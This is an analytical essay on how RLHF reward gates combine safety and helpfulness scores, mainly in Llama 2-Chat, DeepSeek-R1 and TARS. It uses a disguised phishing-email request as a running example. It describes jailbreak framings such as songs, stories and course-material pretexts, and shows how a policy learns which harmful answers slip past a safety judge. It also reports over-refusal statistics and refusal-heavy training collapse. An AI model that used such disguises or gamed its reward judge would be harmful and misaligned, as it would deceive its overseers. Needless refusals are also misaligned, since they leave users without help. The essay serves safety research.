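# Prompt-level and response-level gating of safety and helpfulness rewards under disguised attacks

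## Safety reward, helpfulness reward and disguised requests

Many developers train public-facing language models with two separate scores. A safety reward measures how well a response avoids harmful content, and a helpfulness reward measures how well it serves the request. These aims sometimes conflict. Training needs one number per response, so a rule called the gate sets how much each score counts for a given prompt and response. The gate matters most for disguised attacks, which are harmful requests worded to look benign. If it weights the scores as if such a request were benign, it can reward the answer the developers wanted to prevent.

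### Training with a reward model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe the version behind Meta's chat model Llama 2-Chat. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ for the response people chose and $y_r$ for the one they rejected. The reward model learns by minimising

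$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's.

The language model in training is called the policy, because it amounts to a rule for choosing responses. It then goes round a loop:

1. Sample a prompt from the training set.
2. Sample one or more responses from the policy.
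3. Score each response with the reward model.
4. Adjust the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become likelier.

Touvron and colleagues also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. Without some constraint like this, a policy can find responses that score well on the reward model but don't satisfy the people whose preferences the model is meant to represent.

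In many newer systems, only relative scores matter. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) samples a group of responses to one prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so the choice of reward can determine the direction of the update as well as its size.

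### Why two rewards, and why a gate

Touvron and colleagues collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately and trained a reward model on each, because a response can be helpful but unsafe, as detailed bomb-making instructions would be for someone who asked for them. A single reward model would have had to pick the better response and also tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones.

The two models specialised, though unevenly. On pairs where annotators had called one response significantly better, the safety model agreed with them 94.3% of the time on safety data and 64.6% on helpfulness data. The helpfulness model agreed 80.7% of the time on helpfulness data and 89.9% on safety data, so a helpfulness reward can also detect harm. Its training mix included safety comparisons, which probably explains its accuracy on safety data.

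Separating the two rewards also helps annotators. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In their example, a question about how to become a serial killer, the fuller answer ranks higher for helpfulness and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. With a single ranking, each annotator would have to decide how to weigh the two, and the reward model would learn some average of their decisions. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) also reports that training with split rewards balances safety and refusal better than training with one preference reward applied to every prompt.

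The simplest way to combine the safety and helpfulness scores is to add them with a fixed weight on safety. But if that weight is low enough to keep ordinary answers useful, a very thorough harmful answer may score high enough on helpfulness to outweigh its safety penalty. Dai and colleagues adjust the weight during training, raising it when average harmfulness exceeds a set limit and lowering it when harmfulness is below the limit. At any given moment, however, the same weight applies to a chemistry homework question and a request to build a bomb. A gate varies the balance by prompt or by response. For instance, Llama 2-Chat's gate used the safety reward when a prompt was flagged as unsafe or when the response's safety score was low.

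### Three requests for one email

Suppose someone asks a model for an email that will trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords, and the model refuses. The same person then asks for the email as sample material for a security-awareness course. Someone else, who really is writing such a course, sends the model that second request word for word.

Only the plain request is harmful on its face. The course request is either a disguised attack or honest work, depending on which of the two senders wrote it. Requests like this are called dual-use because they have both legitimate and harmful uses, and their wording doesn't make the intent clear.

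The policy receives only the text, so it has no basis for treating the two senders differently. Anything it writes for the course author it would also write for the attacker, so its answer should be acceptable whichever of them receives it. Refusing would not help the author, and writing a finished message would give the attacker something ready to send. An explanation of how staff can recognise such messages might give the author most of what a course needs while being of little use to the attacker.

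### What a gate can read

A gate can use labels that people or an automated pipeline assign before training, sorting the prompts into harmful and benign. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses such a gate. On prompts labelled harmful, part of the reward depends on how early the policy identifies the harmful intent in its written reasoning. On prompts labelled benign, that part is dropped, and a separate reward model discourages needless refusals. How the course request is rewarded therefore depends on the information the labeller had.

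Prompts generated during training don't come with labels, so a developer can use a judge, a model that labels or scores text, to label each one. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier for this. Its weakness is that it relies on the wording of the prompt, which a disguise changes. It also has to give the attacker's course request and the author's the same label.

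When an attacker model creates training prompts by rewriting seed prompts, the gate can use each seed's label, which is a better basis than the disguised prompt. Seeds are plain requests that the developers already know to be harmful or benign. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses this label to set the judge's criterion. For a benign seed, the judge prefers the more compliant of two responses. For a harmful seed, it prefers the better deflection, meaning safe information on a related subject. The disguise can't affect which criterion applies, because that depends only on the seed's label.

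The rewrite could still drift from the seed's meaning, which would make the seed's class wrong for it. Paulus and colleagues therefore add a faithfulness check. When a rewrite fails, they set the preference between the two responses to 0.5, which favours neither. The larger limit is that prompts written by real users have no seed.

All of these are prompt-level gates. A response-level gate depends on the safety of what the policy wrote. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes the training method used for GPT-5, uses a reward of this kind, so a fully unsafe response receives zero reward however helpful it is. For the course request, the reward would depend on whether the email itself is dangerous. This requires a judge that can recognise a harmful answer, but no assumptions about the sender. The judge in that method reads the prompt alongside the response, so the disguise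 can still affect its judgement.

### Evasion in training, failure in deployment

A disguise can do damage at two points, the first of which is during training. Suppose a prompt-level gate flags the plain request for the password email but misses the course version, and the policy responds to the course version with two refusals and two finished emails. For illustration, let the helpfulness reward be 0.1 for each refusal and 0.9 for each email, and let the safety reward be the reverse. Both rewards then have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Under the safety reward, the refusals would have an advantage of +1 and the emails −1. But because the prompt is unflagged, the helpfulness reward applies, the signs flip, and the update makes a finished password-stealing email more likely.

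This does less harm if the helpfulness reward has learned to penalize harmful content somewhat, as Llama 2-Chat's apparently had, because that would narrow the gap between the scores or even reverse it. Training also cannot reinforce the harmful email if the policy never writes it.

In deployment, the policy answers from the prompt alone, without the gate, labels, seeds or reward models used in training, though perhaps with a separate safety monitor. A disguised attack can succeed here even if the gate never made a mistake, because a policy that received only correct rewards may still have learned to refuse based on visible cues. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) found something close to this in safety tuning on example responses, a different procedure from reinforcement learning. Tuning on refusal statements made models rely on superficial features of the prompt, a habit that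 can lead a model to confuse a question about shooting a person with one about shooting a good photo. Tuning on the reasons without the refusal statements reduced false refusals at a comparable level of safety. Kim and Kim were studying over-refusal, in which a model refuses requests it could have answered safely, but the same habit seems likely to leave a model exposed when an attacker removes the cue.

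The wording of a harmful request can greatly affect whether a finished model answers it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) put 647 harmful requests to Gemma-4-31B-IT in versions that differed only in how plainly they stated the harm, and the model answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. We can't tell from these counts which failure in training caused the difference. Disguised prompts may have slipped past a gate and earned rewards for compliance, or training may have contained few disguised prompts, and refusal never generalised to them.

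The distinction matters for repairs, because a better gate fixes only the rewards. Take a gate that reads seeds, and suppose a share $q$ of the prompts worded like the course request come from harmful seeds. The gate knows which ones. The policy doesn't, so what it faces for a response $y$ to that wording $x$ is the average

$$q\,R_s(x, y) + (1 - q)\,R_h(x, y)$$

with $R_s$ for the safety reward and $R_h$ for the helpfulness reward. Training pushes it towards whatever response does best on the mixture. If $q$ is high that may be a refusal, and the real course author bears the cost. Perfect knowledge of intent in the gate doesn't give the policy any way to tell the two senders apart.

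### Why refusing everything can win

Several recent methods train two models against each other: an attacker that writes adversarial prompts and a defender that learns to answer them well. If every prompt is harmful and only safety is rewarded, a defender that refuses everything gets the top score every time, and nothing in training penalizes it for becoming useless.

Mixing in benign prompts doesn't by itself stop a defender from learning to refuse everything. The first term of the reward used by Wen and colleagues gives $+r_{harm}$ for a safe response and $-r_{harm}$ for an unsafe one. With that term alone, a defender that refuses everything averages $r_{harm}$, the same as one that sorts the prompts perfectly. A defender that sometimes errs on the unsafe side averages less, so refusing everything is the low-risk choice. To prevent what they call an "over-safety" collapse, Wen and colleagues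 added a second term, which gives $+r_{ref}$ for refusing a harmful request or answering a benign one, and $-r_{ref}$ for the opposite. If half the prompts are benign, the defender that refuses everything still averages $r_{harm}$, because its gains and losses on the second term cancel, while the perfect sorter averages $r_{harm} + r_{ref}$.

This measure of helpfulness depends only on whether the defender answered, not on how good the answer was, and it gives a lower score to any response to a harmful request that isn't a refusal. If the course request counted as harmful, a safe explanation of how to spot such emails could score lower than a flat refusal.

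Other methods put the same pressure on the defender through the attacker. Liu and colleagues have the attacker turn benign seeds into innocent prompts that look suspicious, and a refusal counts in the attacker's favour. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts over-refusal on a benign seed as a successful attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) rewards defenders for both resisting an attack and completing their original task, so a defender can't win by stopping work.

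Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, train a small auxiliary model to write a safety prefix for each incoming prompt. They warn that if rewards come only from harmful requests, the model can learn to write a generic refusal prefix for every prompt, so they mix in school maths problems and score those for correctness. Liu and colleagues measured severe over-refusal in a rival method, LLM-LAT, which reduced Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmless questions from the XSTest benchmark from 0.924 to 0.004. LLM-LAT doesn't train an attacker against a defender, so this result shows how severe over-refusal can be but not that attacker-defender training causes it.

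*CHASE* (2026) takes the opposite view and trains its defender only on harmful prompts. It argues that benign prompts would yield almost no training signal because the base model already handles them well, and that the frozen base weights preserve helpfulness while a small add-on module learns to refuse. The first argument is reasonable at the start of training, but the add-on also affects responses to benign prompts. If it began to cause needless refusals, benign prompts would provide a useful signal that training on harmful prompts alone would miss.

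Including a reward term for compliance doesn't guarantee a good balance between safety and helpfulness either. Paulus and colleagues rewarded compliance on benign seeds throughout training. With Llama 3.1 8B, their attack success rate (the share of attacks that draw a harmful response) on disguised prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset fell from 58.6% to 6.4%. But compliance with the dataset's benign look-alikes also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%, and a refusal rate of about 30% is high for a method that rewarded compliance. Yu and colleagues, starting from the same model, reduced attack success on that dataset from 65.9% to 11.8% and kept compliance at 96.0%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges and quite different training recipes.

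## Llama 2-Chat: a prompt flag with a safety-score threshold

When Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023, Touvron and colleagues published the rule that merged its safety and helpfulness scores. Take a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, with a safety score $R_s$ and a helpfulness score $R_h$, both between 0 and 1. The gate returns

$$R_c(x, y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x, y) & \text{if } x \text{ is flagged or } R_s(x, y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x, y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

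The gate is a hybrid because the flag depends on the prompt and the threshold depends on the policy's response. If a disguised attack is not flagged, a harmful response to it must still score at least 0.15 for safety to receive the helpfulness reward. Later systems such as DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and TARS, a safety training method, select the reward by dataset label and have no such check on the response.

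### From the gate to the final reward

The policy doesn't train on $R_c$ directly. Touvron and colleagues pass it through a logit, whiten the result and subtract a penalty:

$$R(x, y) = \text{whiten}\big(\text{logit}(R_c(x, y))\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, reverses the sigmoid that confines scores to between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, the threshold of 0.15 becomes −1.73, and 0.98 becomes 3.89. This stretches differences near 0 and 1, so the step from 0.90 to 0.98 becomes larger than the step from 0.40 to 0.70.

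Whitening subtracts the batch mean from each reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation, much as MAGIC does within a group of responses. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) gives typical code for it, with an option to keep the original mean. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), whitening stabilises training more than squeezing the rewards into a fixed range does. Whitening preserves the ranking of responses within a batch because it shifts and scales all their rewards equally.

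The last term penalises drift from the starting policy $\pi_0$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Its weight $\beta$ was 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Whitened rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so a divergence of 100 lowers the objective for the smaller models by one standard deviation of reward. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a response is harmful, so it helps to preserve the starting policy's behaviour on disguised attacks, whether that policy refused or complied.

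Touvron and colleagues give this formula for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm they used only in the last stage of training. Up to the fourth of their five rounds, they relied on rejection sampling, in which they sampled several answers to a prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest reward. They don't say whether they also used the gate to pick those answers. PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each, so the documented use of the gate covered roughly 100,000 to 200,000 responses per model. This was a fairly small part of Llama 2-Chat's training, which matters when interpreting the finished model's test results.

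### Who flagged the prompts

Touvron and colleagues write that they tagged prompts that might elicit unsafe responses, but they don't say who tagged them or how. The tags most likely came from how the team had collected the prompts. For the safety data, annotators wrote prompts they believed would draw unsafe behaviour and labelled prompts by risk category. The team then reused these adversarial prompts for sampling during reinforcement learning.

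If prompts were flagged because they were written for the safety collection, a prompt would have carried the flag however innocent it looked, just as a rewritten seed keeps its label. Many of these prompts were presumably disguised on purpose, because the annotators worked from a list of attack styles that included role play, metaphor, false premises and appeals to authority.

The gap is in prompts that come from outside the safety team. An annotator working on helpfulness might ask for something with a harmful use without realising it. Users might also invent disguises that the safety team never tried. These disguises don't appear in the training set, so the gate never evaluates them, and whether the finished model refuses them depends on how well it generalises.

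### What the threshold catches

The team chose a threshold of 0.15 to filter out unsafe responses. On the Meta Safety test set, which they held out from their own safety annotations, 89% of the responses that scored below the threshold were unsafe (precision 0.89), but it caught only 55% of all the unsafe responses (recall 0.55). The other 45% scored 0.15 or higher, and on unflagged prompts the gate would have rewarded them for being helpful.

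The safety model can rank responses well and still have a recall of 0.55, because gating depends on a response's absolute score and pairwise accuracy only measures which of two scores is higher. On the test set, the model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of clearly different pairs and 64.5% of all pairs. When a pair contained one safe and one unsafe response, it also scored the safe one higher 94.3% of the time. If an unsafe response gets 0.3 and the safe one beside it gets 0.9, the ranking is correct, but the unsafe response still clears the threshold.

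A higher threshold would have caught more unsafe responses. Touvron and colleagues report that 90.4% of unsafe responses scored below 0.5 after they added a term to the training loss for separating safe responses from unsafe ones, compared with 73.0% without it. If the 0.55 recall and the 90.4% describe the same version of the model, about 35% of unsafe responses scored between 0.15 and 0.5.

The threshold may have been set low to limit false alarms. In the safety preference data, 18% of pairs had one unsafe response and 35% had two, so about 44% of responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, a precision of 0.89 implies that the threshold wrongly caught about 5% of the safe responses. That seems tolerable on adversarial prompts. On ordinary prompts, where perhaps one response in a hundred is unsafe, more than nine in ten of the caught responses would be harmless at the same rates.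 The false-alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary prompts, though, and the team didn't publish the precision at 0.5, so we can't tell how many safe responses a stricter threshold would have wrongly caught.

### A disguised attack without a flag

Suppose the attacker's course request enters training without a flag. The scores that follow are invented for illustration:

- A finished email that the safety model misses earns its helpfulness score, 0.9.
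- A finished email that the safety model catches earns its safety score, 0.05.
- A refusal is safe, so it clears the threshold and earns its helpfulness score, 0.2.

If the safety model catches a share $\rho$ of the emails, writing one earns on average

$$0.05\rho + 0.9(1 - \rho)$$

At a recall of 0.55 this comes to 0.43, more than twice what the refusal earns. The refusal wins only if the recall is above

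$$\rho^* = \frac{0.9 - 0.2}{0.9 - 0.05} \approx 0.82$$

However, the policy trains on the logits of these scores, which favor the refusal more. The three scores become 2.20, −2.94 and −1.39, so the penalty for being caught is relatively larger. At a recall of 0.55, the email still has the higher average, −0.63 against −1.39 for the refusal, but the break-even recall drops to about 0.70. Whitening does not change the break-even recall.

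Some of the real scores resemble the invented ones. Touvron and colleagues show an answer explaining how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up, which scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness, and a refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run, which scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. If neither prompt had a flag, the gate would return 0.98 for the Ponzi answer and 0.20 for the refusal. The team picked these cases to show the two reward models disagreeing, so they are not typical. The Ponzi answer also reads much like an encyclopedia entry, and some people would dispute that it is unsafe.

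The break-even recall depends heavily on how the helpfulness model scores refusals. In another published example, a refusal scored only 0.04 for helpfulness. If the refusal here scored 0.04 instead of 0.2, a harmful email caught with a safety score of 0.05 would receive a higher reward than the refusal, so refusing would not be the better choice even with perfect recall. This can happen because the gate compares one model's safety score with another model's helpfulness score as if they were in the same units. The refusal that scored 0.04 was a response to a harmless prompt, so a low score was appropriate. But a disguised attack also looks harmless, and the helpfulness model may give a refusal of it an equally low score.

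Recall on disguised prompts may also differ from 0.55. The safety model also takes the prompt as input, so a story about a training course could raise the score of an email that would look plainly fraudulent on its own. But a finished fraudulent email may be easier to recognise than much of the test set. Touvron and colleagues don't break recall down by style of attack.

### Learning which harmful answers pass

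The calculation above treats detection as random, with the same probability for every harmful email. But in training, the safety model gives a particular response the same score every time, and the policy can produce more of whatever scores well.

Suppose emails framed as a classroom exercise pass the safety threshold, blunt ones fail, and 45% of the emails initially have the framing. Each framed email earns a reward of 0.9, each blunt one 0.05 and each refusal 0.2, so the updates make framed emails more common and both blunt emails and refusals less common. Once 80% of the emails have the framing, the safety model's recall on the policy's emails has fallen from 0.55 to 0.2 and the average reward for complying has risen from 0.43 to 0.73, even though the safety model hasn't changed.

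For the same reason, a recall above the break-even point gives less protection than it seems to. At a recall of 0.9, the average harmful email earns less than a refusal, but the one in ten that the gate misses still earns 0.9. If the policy samples such emails often enough, training can reinforce them. Any gate that relies on scoring responses carries this risk of the policy exploiting the judge's blind spots.

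As a precaution, Touvron and colleagues collected new preference data every week, using responses from recent versions of the policy, and retrained the reward models on it. They also compared their reward with a more general one trained on open datasets and saw no sign that theirs had drifted away from human preferences. Both measures would help if annotators came across the responses that were getting past the gate, but neither specifically tested disguised attacks.

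Llama 2-Chat's red-teamers, people hired or assigned to provoke failures, saw early models call content inappropriate and then supply it anyway. Such answers might confuse a safety model. According to the team, later versions stopped doing this, but the team doesn't say what safety scores the answers had received.

### The jump at 0.15

A response just under the threshold receives a reward slightly below 0.15, while one just over it receives its full helpfulness score. Examples published by Touvron and colleagues show how much this can matter. They trained versions of the model on different amounts of safety data and asked each for "hilariously spicy" jokes to use at a comedy roast. The safety and helpfulness scores in the table are theirs. The other columns show the result of applying the gate to those scores, with and without a flag, and the product of the two scores for comparison.

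| Response (share of safety data used) | Safety | Helpfulness | Gate, no flag | Gate, flag | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting jokes (1%) | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Insulting jokes (10%) | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Objection, then milder jokes (25%) | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Refusal with general advice (50%) | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| Refusal with general advice (100%) | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.35 |

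When a prompt isn't flagged, raising the safety score from 0.05 to 0.18 raises the reward from 0.05 to 0.66. Raising it further to 0.91 lowers the reward to 0.48, because the safety score adds nothing to the reward once it passes the threshold. Of the three responses, the one that barely passes gets the highest reward. Errors in the safety score matter most near the threshold of 0.15, where a small error can change which reward model's score is used.

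*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Llama 2 rule and argues that multiplying the safety and helpfulness rewards approximates a threshold when both are on the same scale. In the roast example, the approximation is good for the lowest safety scores but poor just above 0.15. Multiplying moves the jokes that barely pass the threshold from first place to fourth and puts the milder jokes on top. Replacing the threshold with a product would therefore change what the policy learns to write, even if the two rules agree on most responses.

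Another way to remove the jump is to use a penalty that stays at zero up to a safety limit and then grows steadily, though someone still has to decide how strict it should be. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses this kind of penalty. With a fixed weight of 30, every response ended up within the limit, including responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. However, the penalty also suppressed safe, potentially useful responses that were close to the limit. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, only about half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts moved within the limit.

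Safe RLHF, which adjusts a weight on harm during training, also avoids a jump in reward at a threshold, but it limits the average harm over all prompts, whereas the Llama 2 threshold applies to each response separately. If disguised attacks are rare, the average can stay under the limit while the policy complies with most of them. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that replace this average. HC-RLHF requires a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, which should make it more sensitive to rare but serious failures.

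### Flagged prompts and the cost to helpfulness

The opposite error is possible on a flagged prompt, because the reward there doesn't include helpfulness. Touvron and colleagues give an example where the user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, who considers pineapple on it "an abomination", and then invites her out for a slice. The version trained on half of the safety data played along and scored 0.44 for safety and 0.81 for helpfulness. The version trained on all of it declined and lectured the user about respectful language, scoring 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness.

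Without a flag, playing along scores higher than the lecture, 0.81 to 0.04, but with a flag the lecture scores higher, 0.70 to 0.44. Nothing indicates that this prompt was flagged. But annotators trying to write adversarial prompts will sometimes write harmless ones, and those are flagged too if the flag is applied to the whole collection.

The safety score can also reflect a response's quality. Under the annotation guidelines, a good response addresses any immediate danger, explains the risks and adds further information if possible. The team also mixed 10% helpfulness data into the safety model's training, which they found especially useful for comparing two safe responses. But when both responses were safe, the model's preference matched the annotators' in only 56.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. So on a flagged version of the course request, the reward would barely distinguish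 a flat refusal from a useful explanation of how staff can spot a fraudulent email.

### How the finished model handled adversarial prompts

For their main safety evaluation, Touvron and colleagues collected 1,351 single adversarial prompts and 623 longer conversations. Three annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and a response counted as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or a 2. The 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat produced violations on 4.45% of prompts, compared with 3.88% for Falcon, an open model of similar size. But Falcon tended to reply in a sentence or two and was much less helpful. In general, the models produced more violations in longer conversations than on single prompts.

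Some of the published test prompts are disguised, or at least dual-use. In one, the user says they work in demolition and need to know how to use dynamite before a building falls on someone. Another asks what a person might consider if they wanted to learn about starting a car without a key. The largest Llama 2-Chat refused that request and suggested a locksmith. The team reports violations by risk category and conversation length, but not by style of attack, so the violation rate for disguised requests could be higher than a low overall rate suggests.

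More than 350 people red-teamed Llama 2-Chat over several months. They found that early models reliably produced content they otherwise withheld when asked for it as a song or a story, and that it also helped to wrap a request in "positive, progressive, and empowering" language. The team used the results in further training, and the number of successful attacks each person wrote per hour against the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45. On average, each new version also resisted 90% of the attacks that had worked on the previous one. These are large improvements, but the red-teamers were often testing with disguises that the team already knew about.

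### How often it refused harmless requests

Touvron and colleagues used a classifier to measure false refusals on two sets of prompts. The rate never exceeded about 0.05% on the ordinary helpfulness set. It ranged from 15% to 27% on 210 borderline prompts, which contain alarming words but ask for nothing unsafe, and it rose with the amount of safety data. One borderline prompt asked for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, and the model replied with a warning about cocaine. The team concedes that its safety tuning sometimes "goes too far".

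Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem with *XSTest*, an outside test of 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. They read the answers themselves instead of relying on a classifier. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat fully refused 38% of the questions and partly refused another 21.6%, while GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Llama 2-Chat did worst on questions that mention violence in an explicitly safe setting, such as how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. It fully refused 24 of those 25 questions.

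Much of this came from Meta's original system prompt, which Röttger and colleagues used in that test. A system prompt is a standing instruction that precedes the user's message, and this one tells the model to avoid harmful content. When they removed it, full refusals fell to 14% and partial ones to 15.6%. The weights were the same in both runs, so reinforcement learning can't explain the difference. Reinforcement learning could have contributed to the remaining refusals, which Röttger and colleagues attribute to the model being overly sensitive to particular words. A reward that ignores helpfulness on flagged prompts would encourage this oversensitivity if alarming words were more common in those prompts. So would the supervised examples of safe answers that the model trained on first.

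### No experiment isolates the gate

Touvron and colleagues don't report a comparison of policies trained with the flag alone, the threshold alone and both. Testing such policies on disguised attacks and harmless look-alikes would be the obvious way to find out what the gate contributed. The paper also doesn't compare different thresholds in training or test a weighted sum in place of the gate.

The Llama 2 paper's ablations, experiments that change one part of the training at a time, don't test the scoring rule. One compares versions trained with and without adversarial prompts during reinforcement learning, using the same rule for both. Safety scores rose with the adversarial prompts and helpfulness scores held steady. That supports including such prompts, many of which presumably carried the flag. The scores came from the team's own reward models, so harmful answers that the safety model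 missed in training would probably have gone unnoticed here as well.

A second ablation varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 examples while keeping roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples. Average safety improved a great deal, and average helpfulness barely changed. The roast and pizza responses and the rising false refusals also come from this ablation. The team describes it as a change to the reinforcement learning stage, but the recipe they give is for supervised fine-tuning, run for two epochs, so the gate may have played no part.

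The third concerns context distillation, in which the model answers an adversarial prompt preceded by a safety instruction, then trains on the prompt and answer without the instruction. Distillation raised the safety scores of poor responses but could make good ones vague, so the team kept a new answer only if the safety model scored it above the original. Here too a response's safety score determines what the policy learns from, but it is compared with another response's score instead of a fixed threshold.

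Later work hasn't isolated the effect of the Llama 2 rule. Zhang and colleagues list it among the existing ways to combine rewards, but use a weighted sum to represent the whole group in their experiments. Their benchmark includes the finished Llama 2-Chat, whose scores reflect the combined effect of all its training.

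## DeepSeek-R1 and TARS: the dataset label chooses the reward

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has a simpler gate than Llama 2-Chat. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, place every general query in either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset, and the dataset determines which reward model scores the responses:

$$R_{\text{general}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} R_s(y) & \text{if } x \text{ is in the safety dataset} \\ R_h(x, y) & \text{if } x \text{ is in the helpfulness dataset} \end{cases}$$

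General queries include creative writing, role play and factual questions. A separate set of rules covers maths and coding problems, which have checkable answers.

The policy writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer. The safety reward covers both parts, but the helpfulness reward covers only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. On a helpfulness prompt, then, neither reward model checks the reasoning for harmful content.

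This gate operated only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning, when the team added general prompts. The team kept this period short because longer training against a preference model risked reward hacking (raising the score without improving the answers). If the batch size stayed at 512, the gate handled at most about 205,000 responses, close to the upper estimate for Llama 2-Chat. The general prompts consisted of 66,000 helpfulness questions and 12,000 safety questions.

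### What the two reward models learned from

To train the safety reward model, Guo and colleagues collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses labelled safe or unsafe. The reward model learned to classify single responses instead of ranking pairs. It therefore gives each response an absolute score, which a threshold like Llama 2's requires, but the gate doesn't use that score on helpfulness prompts.

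DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs. Its earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the response order randomised, and the team kept only pairs where the averaged judgments clearly favoured one response. The judging instructions cover correctness, relevance, concision, creativity and missing information, but don't mention harm.

DeepSeek-V3 may still have preferred safe answers because of its own safety training. Its instructions also required it to write its own answer before comparing the two, and for an openly harmful request that answer would often be a refusal. This helps least with disguised attacks, since DeepSeek-V3 could miss the harm too. Llama 2's helpfulness model could learn about harm more directly because its training mix included safety comparisons.

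### When a harmful prompt has a harmless label

Suppose the attacker's request for a sample password-stealing email is in the helpfulness dataset. Without Llama 2's safety threshold, a finished email gets its helpfulness score even if the safety model would have flagged it as unsafe. With the invented scores used earlier for Llama 2, every finished email would get 0.9 and every refusal 0.2.

Such prompts could plausibly get into the data. The questions in the preference pairs came from public datasets and from users who agreed to share their conversations. If the reinforcement learning prompts had similar origins, some may have been disguised requests from real users.

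Guo and colleagues tested the finished model on 1,120 harmful or sensitive questions, first alone and then combined with jailbreak instructions drawn from a set of 2,232. GPT-4o classified each response as safe, unsafe or a rejection.

| Model | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Rejected, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
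| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 was very easy to jailbreak, but the gate may not be the reason. The team built R1's reward models on DeepSeek-V3's pipeline, with a similar mix of training prompts, and DeepSeek-V3 did much better on this test. A jailbreak instruction can also leave the harmful question undisguised. The policy may have been trained on too few jailbreaks, however they were labeled.

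The risk control system in the last row operates only in deployment. It checks the user's message against a list of keywords, sends matching messages and their responses to DeepSeek-V3 for review, and retracts responses that fail. The test prompts included the original questions, so they still contained alarming words for the system to match. A request reworded to avoid those words might never reach DeepSeek-V3 for review.

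### TARS: a moderation score or a preference score

TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), the method in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, also chooses the reward by label. Its reward is

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_f \cdot \begin{cases} r_s & \text{for harmful prompts} \\ r_h & \text{for harmless and ambiguous prompts} \end{cases}$$

The format term $r_f$ is 1 if the response marks off its reasoning correctly and 0 otherwise. The ambiguous prompts are harmless requests that look toxic. For these and for ordinary harmless prompts, $r_h$ is the score from GRM, an open-source model of general human preferences, mapped to the range 0 to 1.

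The safety reward comes from the Moderation API, a service that rates text for harassment, hate, violence and other kinds of harm. With $s_{\max}$ for the highest of these ratings on the final answer,

$$r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_{\max} < 0.1 \\ 1 - s_{\max} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A refusal, a blank answer and a useful safe explanation can therefore all earn the full reward on a harmful prompt. When the TARS team trained on harmful prompts alone, the policy increasingly refused, even when asked how to shoot a goal in football. The team fixed this by adding harmless and ambiguous prompts.

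Even when the label correctly selects the safety reward, that reward can fail to penalize harm. A polished phishing email contains no hate or violence, so it might get a low moderation rating and therefore a high reward.

### Split rewards against a single reward

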